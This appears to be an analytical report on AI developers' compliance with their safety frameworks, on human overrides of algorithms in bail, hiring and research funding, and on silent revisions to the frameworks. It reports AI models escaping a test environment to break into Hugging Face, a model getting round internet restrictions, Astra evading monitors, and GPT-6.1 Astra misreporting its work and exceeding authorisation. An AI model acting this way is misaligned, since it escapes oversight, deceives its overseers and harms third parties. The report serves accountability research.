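Gallagher describes two more releases. These accounts come from a critic, so they are weaker evidence than a company's own documents.

In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Because the rule contained no exception for coding models and xAI announced one only when it needed it, the decision was closer to an override than a normal application of the rule. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That model may have been more honest, but the score is so close to the limit that an auditor would want to know how many times xAI ran the test.

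Google's framework requires new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional tests and found it safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

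If Google did test the new system beforehand, its mistake was reporting late rather than failing to test. Its rule also required only a test, not a hold on release. A developer can comply with that kind of rule however dangerous the result is, unless another rule specifies what to do next.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it hadn't released. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated Sol High. If either model was Critical, OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

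Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several specialists who thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation. The company didn't answer and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

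A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show whether this condition was met. Johnston accepted that it might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. One successful attack is also weak evidence that a model could break into many systems.

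The second condition gives the critics a stronger case. A model meets it if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Nobody had told these models to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI could argue that the method wasn't new or that the target wasn't well defended, and the framework includes no way to measure either.

OpenAI wrote on August 7 that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical. In September it said that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave the other July model that rating. The available evidence isn't enough to show that this was wrong. However, a break-in at another company is a better test of hacking ability than most benchmarks, and OpenAI could have explained why the break-in didn't warrant a Critical rating.

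The case against OpenAI over misalignment safeguards is stronger than it was in February. OpenAI had said it needed these safeguards for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and models that worked for days without direction seem to have had both. Its remaining defence is that the requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, and a test isn't quite a deployment. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs. Constantin reported that the company wasn't monitoring the unreleased model during the test because it had underestimated what the model could do.

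After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", including the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI took these measures in response to an urgent case and didn't attribute them to a Critical rating for the models involved.

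### GPT-6 Astra

Within weeks, OpenAI was again considering whether a model was Critical, this time one that hadn't taken part in the attack. When it announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it also paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily, so the delay probably wasn't legally required.

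OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that experts tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Through the browser, it could take over a computer when someone opened a single file.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how "halt further development" is read. The company never stopped all development. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, and on August 28 OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which it had been holding back. On a strict reading, the rule required all development to stop. OpenAI's defenders could reply that the halt was supposed to last only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and that any work that met them could continue.

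The defenders' reading is reasonable, but the framework was supposed to make such improvisation unnecessary. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The 2025 version didn't specify the Critical safeguards, and OpenAI announced a revision only after the warning about Astra. So OpenAI had to write the standard while under pressure to release the model it would apply to.

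OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber features. By comparison, every logged-in user of GPT-5.3-Codex had access to its strongest cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring.

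The main evidence for the safeguards came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face test and planted tempting targets around the assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

But whether Astra is better aligned than Sol depends on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI relies on to catch misbehaviour, and that it could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.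 Those attacks took place in simulations, so they don't show how often the released model would do the same with its safeguards on.

OpenAI admitted that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An organisation that misses a flaw because of the restrictions is worse off if a criminal finds it first.

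OpenAI used a similar approach in November for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave it first to a small group of vetted customers. On the same day, OpenAI gave more customers access to the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which had been rated High. So far, a Critical rating has affected who can use a model, and when, more than whether OpenAI releases it.

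### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the work users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

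Jain said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to carry on without asking permission. The hold is more believable because the fault came from a feature that customers wanted.

The framework doesn't clearly cover this decision. OpenAI cited its alignment standards, which it had raised after the Hugging Face incident, and didn't say that the model had crossed a new threshold. An auditor could classify the hold as compliance with the raised standards or as a voluntary decision. To decide which, the auditor would need to know what the standards were before the test.

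OpenAI probably lost some revenue and publicity by withholding the model, since it did so just before its developer conference. It would have lost more by withholding a whole generation of models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and links to an announcement of GPT-6.1 Sol. The available reports don't include the test results, so outsiders can't compare the withheld model with the released ones.

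### Use inside the company

Most public attention goes to external releases, but the two most serious disputes, over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face incident, were about models used inside OpenAI. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for the test, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A company can therefore protect its customers well and still let a dangerous model act freely on its own computers.

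Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had done this with Claude Opus 4.6, as with its other frontier models. Staff used it heavily to write code and generate data. A rule that applies only at release would not prevent harm during this period. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover models that it uses only internally, but the company doesn't prepare one before each new use.

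OpenAI's rules for internal use became clearer after July. Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it for their work. In November, OpenAI described stage-by-stage reviews that treat internal deployment separately from research and external deployment. The company also trained frontier models without live internet access. It gave its models less freedom during training because it knows less about how they behave at that stage.

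An incident at OpenAI offers a rare comparison between an internal rule and what staff did. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. On September 20, a research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later.

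The software was twice as fast as its target. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the staff were about two hours late. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions, a much larger pause than the rule for a single alert required.

Outsiders know about this delay only because OpenAI reported it. A public release has a date that anyone can check, but internal use often starts gradually and without an announcement. An analyst should therefore use separate two-by-two tables for internal and external decisions. Otherwise, a developer's well-documented product launches could hide a poor record on internal use.

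### The decisions compared

The last column of the table gives the direction of each departure and its most likely cause. "Looser" means the developer relaxed its rule, or did less than the rule required under at least one serious reading. "Stricter" means the developer did more than the rule clearly required.

| Case and rating | Rule then in force | Decision and stated reason | Who disputes it | Cause and direction |
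| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024: medium | Test first; release only at medium or below | Released after about a week of tests; OpenAI said it cut no corners | Anonymous staff | Competition; looser |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025: weapons threshold not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards for a model past the threshold | Applied the safeguards without proof that the model needed them | Little or no dispute | Precaution; stricter |
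| ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Protection against a wider group of insiders | Narrowed eight days before the release of Opus 4; Anthropic considered the change minor | Greenblatt | Possibly competition; looser |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025: 71.9% on MASK | No deployment above 50% | Released; xAI said the rule didn't apply to a coding model | The Midas Project | Unwritten exception; looser |
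| GPT-5.3-Codex, public release, February 2026: treated as High | Sufficient safeguards against misuse at High | Applied them because OpenAI couldn't rule out High | Little or no dispute | Precaution; stricter |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, internal use | Safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment | Went ahead without them; OpenAI said the model lacked long-range autonomy | The Midas Project, Calvin, Mowshowitz, Adler | Ambiguous wording; looser |
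| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: no separate rating published | New evaluations after a material improvement | Released; Google said earlier evaluations applied, then cited extra tests | The Midas Project | Ambiguous wording; looser |
| Models in the Hugging Face incident, July 2026: Sol rated High | Halt development at Critical | No Critical rating; OpenAI didn't answer the question at the time | Johnston, Calvin | Ambiguous wording; looser |
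| Training pause after the incident | No pause required below Critical | Paused some training for two weeks to improve security | Little or no dispute | Urgent case; stricter |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026: Critical | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | Paused some work, then released with restricted cyber features; OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | Government tests raise doubts about its alignment | Rule followed, if a partial halt is enough |
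| Research model, September 2026: no public rating | Pause the activity if staff can't dismiss a serious alert | Stopped the run late, then paused work on the most capable models | Little or no dispute | Urgent case; stricter overall |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: no new threshold cited | Internal alignment standards | Withheld for deception and exceeding its authority | Little or no dispute | Precaution; stricter |
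| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026: Critical | Sufficient safeguards at Critical | Released to vetted customers | Little or no dispute | Rule followed, on OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic's next frontier model, November 2026: still untrained | No delay required | Postponed the first stage of training to January to improve safety | Little or no dispute | Precaution; stricter |

Six departures are looser and six are stricter. Critics, journalists or anonymous staff drew attention to the looser ones, while the developers themselves announced the stricter ones. People who think most departures are well reasoned would expect an even split, but it could simply mean that the two sides have publicised about the same number of cases.

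The timing is more informative. Four of the six stricter cases came after the Hugging Face incident, and none of the looser ones did. Developers may have learned from the incident or become more careful because regulators and journalists were watching. More capable models also gave them better reasons to be careful. A few months of decisions aren't enough to separate these explanations, and critics may not yet have found the looser decisions from that autumn.

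The causes also overlap. Only the staff accounts of the GPT-4o release directly describe pressure from a launch date. In the three cases of ambiguous wording, the developer chose the reading that let it go ahead. Competition could explain that choice, but so could honest disagreement about a badly written rule.

### Why there is no compliance rate

The share of required holds that developers carried out depends on how the rules are read and what counts as a hold. On the critics' readings, rules required a hold in at least four cases: Grok Code Fast 1, the internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, the models in the Hugging Face incident and Astra. If only a complete halt counts, the developers complied in none of these, so the rate is 0%. On the developers' own readings, only Astra required a hold and a partial one was enough, so the rate is 100%.

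Most of these cases are in the table only because somebody disputed them or a company wanted to publicise them, so agreeing on the wording wouldn't solve the problem. Ordinary releases that followed the rules rarely attract attention. The table omits GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, and dozens of other models that may have complied without difficulty. If a developer followed its rule 48 times and broke it twice, a list of disputes would contain the two breaches and perhaps one of the 48 compliant releases.

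Unannounced decisions to hold back a release are also missing, unless they appear in a document like Anthropic's share filing. Internal breaches that caused no visible harm are missing as well. If the unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment but reached only an empty server, outsiders might never have learned that nobody was monitoring it.

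## Whether overrides improve on the ranking

Even a complete list of departures from the ranking wouldn't show whether they did any harm. A director who repairs Ferry Bridge before the higher-ranked Mill Bridge lowers the match rate, but drivers are worse off only if Mill Bridge was the better choice. That is hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened if the director had followed the ranking.

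### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a court has 100 defendants awaiting trial. An algorithm scores their risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) and recommends releasing 80 and detaining 20. The judge also releases 80, but detains ten people the algorithm would release and releases ten it would detain.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
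| Release | Release | 70 | 7 |
| Detain | Release | 10 | 2 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 10 | Unknown |

Data on released defendants alone cannot show whether the overrides were a mistake. The misconduct rate is 20% in the overridden cases and 10% in the others, but the judge released those ten high-scoring people instead of ten low-scoring ones, and nobody saw how the low-scoring ten would have behaved because they were in jail. If four of them would have misbehaved, following the algorithm would have led to 11 cases of misconduct, compared with nine under the judge's decisions. If none of them would have, the algorithm would have done better than the judge, with seven.

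Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision selects which cases get an outcome (a "label"). The analyst can't assume that the ten detained defendants would have behaved like the 70 others with low scores, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the score left out, such as a threat against a witness.

The uncertainty can be very large. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that the share of judges who did worse than an algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% between the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants.

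### Judges who overrode bail recommendations

Angelova and colleagues then found a way to narrow that range. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The method works because the court assigned judges by shift, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants, and some judges were much more lenient than others. A judge who released every low-scoring defendant would show the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the kind of defendant that stricter judges detain. Where no judge is quite that lenient, the researchers can extrapolate from the others. If judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 12% of those they release,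 and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, a straight line gives 14% for a judge who releases them all.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 75% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. Without this step, a judge who simply preferred to detain more people would look better at predicting risk than she was.

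An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, but would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Detention still prevented some misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released. But the judges could have prevented more by detaining different people.

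The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, even though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the imitation, so they were probably getting something useful from information the algorithm didn't have. The others did worse than the imitation, which suggests that the extra information was confusing them.

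In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest was almost no help in predicting the next defendant's behaviour.

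The estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so the researchers are more confident about what share of judges are good than about which ones are. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so the differences weren't just luck.

The test also assumes that a judge's only goal is to prevent misconduct at a given release rate. That matches the law in this city, and the result was similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its social cost. The test would be less fair to a manager with several legitimate goals, like the director who wanted a sound bridge near a new hospital.

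### Managers who overrode hiring tests

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use it but let them hire whomever they liked. The study measured success mainly by how long workers stayed. The typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

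The researchers started from a simple model of why a manager might ignore the test. If *a* is an applicant's value to the firm, *b* is the manager's private liking for the applicant and *k* is the manager's bias, from 0 to 1, then the manager tries to maximise

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Suppose one applicant has an *a* of 10 and a *b* of 0, and another has an *a* of 8 and a *b* of 6. A manager with a *k* of 0.1 values them at 9 and 7.8 and hires the first. A manager with a *k* of 0.5 values them at 5 and 7 and hires the second, so the firm loses 2. In this model, *b* can also stand for an honest mistake, such as too much faith in an interview.

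A manager who knows something useful about *a* that the test missed will also override it more often. A high override rate could therefore come from good information or strong bias, and we can distinguish the two only by looking at the results. If information were the main reason, the managers who overrode the test most should have hired the best workers.

To compare managers fairly, Hoffman and colleagues calculated a rate of overrides, which they call exceptions. They counted every pair in which a manager hired someone with a worse colour and left out someone with a better one, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. If three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow was chosen over two greens, which makes two pairs. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate across the firms was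 22%.

The test helped, as workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. But among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who overrode it more often made hires who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the override rate, about 10 percentage points, was associated with job tenures 6% to 7% shorter.

The selective labels problem is milder here because some rejected applicants got hired later. Greens whom a manager passed over for a yellow and hired in a later month stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though this difference could be due to chance. The differences were clearer when managers had chosen reds, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

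Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent overrides may be cases where a green applicant turned down an offer. Their result held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when such cases are less likely. They also checked whether managers were choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more. They found no sign that managers with more overrides hired more productive workers, but they had output data for only about a quarter of hires.

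These were simple jobs, and the managers usually didn't supervise the people they hired. An interview probably reveals more about a senior engineer than about someone who will enter data for three months. The study is good evidence that frequent overriding can be a bad sign, but weak evidence about work that depends heavily on expertise.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

The score worked as intended in both of these studies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a rare case in which it didn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a computer showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and in the most serious cases they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a call uninvestigated. A fault in the system made some of the scores wrong, and nobody noticed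 until later.

The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls, leaving out those where staff had no choice and those removed by other exclusions. Staff investigated 66% of all calls the system flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

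The visits that followed suggest these were good decisions. Social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of other investigations in the same range. But nobody visited the families whose calls staff had screened out, so there are no outcomes for the cases where staff might have been wrong to do nothing.

This result is more compatible with the bail study than it looks. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the algorithm should have displayed, regardless of whether it correctly predicted what happened to the child. The staff could also open the original records, which still contained the correct information. The staff were catching a malfunction, whereas the judges were trying to predict better than a working algorithm, and a person may be good at the first task but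 bad at the second.

Even so, staff investigated most of the calls flagged by mistake. An organisation that relies on overrides will catch some bad scores, but it would do better to check the scores as well.

### Funding research out of score order

Research funding is the closest parallel to an AI developer's safety research queue because research proposals, unlike repetitive bail and hiring decisions, differ greatly from one another and may take years to produce useful results.

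The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency that funds unconventional energy technology, asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its programme directors choose which to fund. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) confirms that the agency does not strictly follow the reviewers' ranking. Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) examined proposals from 2009 to 2015 and found that about half of the funded projects had been selected despite low scores.

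Directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer loved them. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.7, so it ranks below one with three 4s. An agency looking for a few breakthroughs may sensibly prefer the first, because two experts thought it outstanding. A former director likewise says in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation* that staff narrowed the pile to proposals with at least one extremely enthusiastic reader.

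The low-scoring projects did as well on average as the other funded projects on short-term measures of publications, intellectual property and progress towards the market. So the directors gave up little by ignoring the scores, at least in the short run.

A better comparison would be with the proposals that lost their places to low scorers, but those never got ARPA-E's money, so nobody knows how they would have done with it. They could have done much better than the high scorers that the directors did fund, though that would be a little surprising. The scores may also have been weak predictors of results. Goldstein and Kearney cite research on another agency's grants in which reviewers' scores predicted results only among the very best proposals. If the same is true of ARPA-E, a lottery among reasonable proposals might have done about as well as the directors.

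Short-term measures also don't capture ARPA-E's purpose, which is to transform energy technology. A project could produce several patents and change nothing. (Kearney discloses that he is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests the opposite. Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness studied NIH fellowships for young scientists, which programme officers can award out of score order. They found that reviewers' scores predicted good science and an independent research career better than the officers' choices did, according to the University of Kansas's *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020).

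Missing outcomes are less of a problem here, because rejected applicants can still apply to NIH again. But the fellowship itself improves their chances. In a separate study of people who applied between 1996 and 2008, Heggeness and Ginther estimated that it raised the chance of a later NIH award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The applicants whom officers moved up could therefore do better than those they skipped, even if they were weaker to begin with. Suppose 25% of those moved up win a later award, against 20% of those skipped. If the fellowship added 7 points, only 18% of those moved up would have won one without it, so the skipped applicants were the stronger group.

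A later NIH award is also an odd test of scientific talent, because other reviewers help decide who gets it. Reviewers may just be good at predicting what future reviewers will like. An officer who backed an unfashionable scientist would look bad on this measure even if the science proved important.

The findings from the two agencies therefore don't conflict. ARPA-E's directors were looking for unusual projects and did no worse on early results, while NIH's officers were choosing people for conventional scientific careers and did worse. A safety team might reasonably follow its scores closely for routine projects, such as improving a filter, and give managers more freedom with speculative ones, such as developing a new way to detect deception.

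### When discretion helps

People who override successfully seem to know something relevant that the score leaves out, as the better judges did, and the hotline staff who opened the original records. But extra information isn't enough. All the judges received the same kind of report, with notes on things like threats and mental illness, and most would have done better to ignore the information the algorithm didn't use.

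People who override a ranking also need to find out when they were wrong. The evidence for this is more indirect, because none of these studies varied feedback. Judges with more years in the job were no better at overriding, and the selective labels problem may be part of the reason. A judge may read in the newspaper about someone dangerous they released, but never learns that someone they detained would have been harmless. The hiring managers rarely worked with the people they had hired, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving such managers more information about how their hires turn out.

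Finally, the person deciding should have no personal stake in the outcome. ARPA-E passes a proposal to a different director when the usual one has a conflict of interest. It also hires directors for terms of about three years, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices or accumulate influence.

Decision-makers can have blame at stake rather than money. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so overriding the advice less often doesn't seem to have improved the judges' decisions.

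Recommendations can also protect decision-makers from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, which fits the idea that judges expect less blame for leniency when it was recommended. A low override rate may therefore mean that people want to avoid blame, rather than that they agree with the score.

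A finding about one group of officials also may not apply to whoever replaces them. The Good Science Project points out that US regulations make NIH reviewers' recommendations advisory, so someone has always had the power to depart from them. Ginexi's *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant* describes a newer presidential order that directs senior political appointees to use their own judgement on grants and not routinely defer to others. Appointees have different knowledge and stakes from programme officers, so Ginther and Heggeness's results are weak evidence of how well appointees will choose.

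### Do AI release decisions meet these conditions?

AI developers have private information. Their staff can read transcripts of a model's behaviour, talk to the testers and judge whether a test was too easy. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on behaviour that its published capability thresholds didn't clearly cover. This is a good argument for letting people be stricter than a rule whose tests are known to be incomplete.

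Developers get quick feedback on some overrides and little or none on others. A developer often learns within days that users have found a way past a filter, but it may never learn that a criminal used its model to plan an attack. The worst harms are too rare to learn from. If each of ten lenient overrides carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would be an 82% chance that no disaster occurred, and the executives responsible could easily conclude that they had good judgement.

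Release decisions meet the last condition least well, because executives have a stake in revenue and the share price. In Hoffman and colleagues' terms, executives may have excellent information about *a* and still have a large *k*. Their stake affects lenient overrides more than strict ones, since delaying a launch normally costs the company money.

Decisions about safety research are closer to ARPA-E's situation. When a research manager moves an engineer from one safety project to another, usually no launch depends on the choice, although managers may favour their own ideas. However, the feedback is slower.

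### What data would allow the same test?

The bail study needed several things that AI developers mostly lack.

| Needed for the test | Bail study | AI releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many similar decisions | 37,855 cases | Dozens of models, all different |
| A recommendation fixed beforehand | A risk score and advice to release or detain | A rule that often leaves room for interpretation |
| Different people deciding similar cases | 62 judges, assigned by shift | Usually one group of leaders per company |
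| A measurable outcome | Missed court dates and new arrests | Incidents that outsiders may never trace to a model |

New releases won't soon provide enough data to show whether overrides improve on the ranking. Suppose 10% of releases that follow the rule lead to a serious incident, and good overrides cut that to 5%. An analyst would need more than 400 releases that follow the rule, and as many that override it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

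Developers could learn faster from smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether to exempt a customer from a filter or dismiss a warning about an AI agent. They could record what the rule recommended, what the employee chose and what happened next. Where the employee and the rule disagree and neither option could do much harm, the developer could follow the rule in a random tenth of cases. With 5,000 such disagreements a year, it would see how the rule's recommendation turned out in 500 cases where staff wanted to reject it.

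Warnings about AI agents are especially suitable for testing whether overrides improve on the ranking, because an investigator can read an agent's logs whether or not staff stopped it. The investigator can then spot a false alarm, whereas nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have been harmless if released. Investigators would still have to judge what a stopped agent would have done next.

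A model that a company holds back is also easier to study than a detained person, because the developer can keep a copy and test it again a year later with better methods. If the new tests find the model safe, the hold was probably unnecessary. If they find a danger that the original tests missed, the staff who held it back were right to distrust the score. The developer should run the same tests on models it released, or it will learn only about its cautious decisions. What happens after a rival releases a similar model is also evidence, although the rival may have different safeguards and customers.

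For a safety research queue, the developer would need the same complete records that an auditor would, including the scores of rejected proposals. Even NIH has had trouble keeping such records. The US health department's Office of Inspector General reviewed grants that NIH institutes had funded out of rank order and concluded, in *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements to Document Peer Review*, that the institutes could do more to track and explain their decisions.

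The developer could then fund a few projects near the cut-off by lottery and compare them with those its managers picked from the same range. With only six lottery places a year, one company would take a long time to get a clear answer, so several developers would have to use the same scoring scheme and pool their results.

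## Changing rules, legal duties and outside checks

All of these tests compare a decision with an earlier rule. But a company can also make the two match by changing the rule, and outsiders can only argue about a change if they know it happened. Zhu measured how much outsiders could learn from developers' own explanations of their revisions.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The commitments ranged in strength from "we must" to "we may". Zhu counted a change as material, rather than mere rewording, if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what had to happen next.

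Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and sorted the changes into three groups.

| Group | What a reader of the account learns | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog included the change |
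| Partly announced | Something changed in this area, but not how | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting" the schedule |
| Silent | Nothing about this change | OpenAI reduced a promise of access for governments and outside researchers to a discretionary clause, which none of its 12 changelog items mentioned |

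If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes, the *silent revision rate* has two versions:

strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy contained 86 material changes, of which Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is 67% (58/86). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31% (27/86).

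Across the eight pairs where the developer published any explanation of its revisions, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which explained none of its revisions. In 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on how often a model could lie in the MASK test. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit with a general standard of acceptable risk.

The rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the documents. If a developer announces a change to its testing rules in one vague line, splitting those rules into ten commitments can make that line count as ten vague announcements. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

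Long explanations didn't help readers much. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. The surest way to avoid omissions is to publish a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while its written summaries fully identified only three, but a redline doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the 2026 rewrite.

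### Weakened commitments

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments number about 250, slightly more than the 230 that developers weakened, removed or moved. But these counts give every commitment equal weight, and adding a promise to publish a report doesn't make up for losing a promise to stop training.

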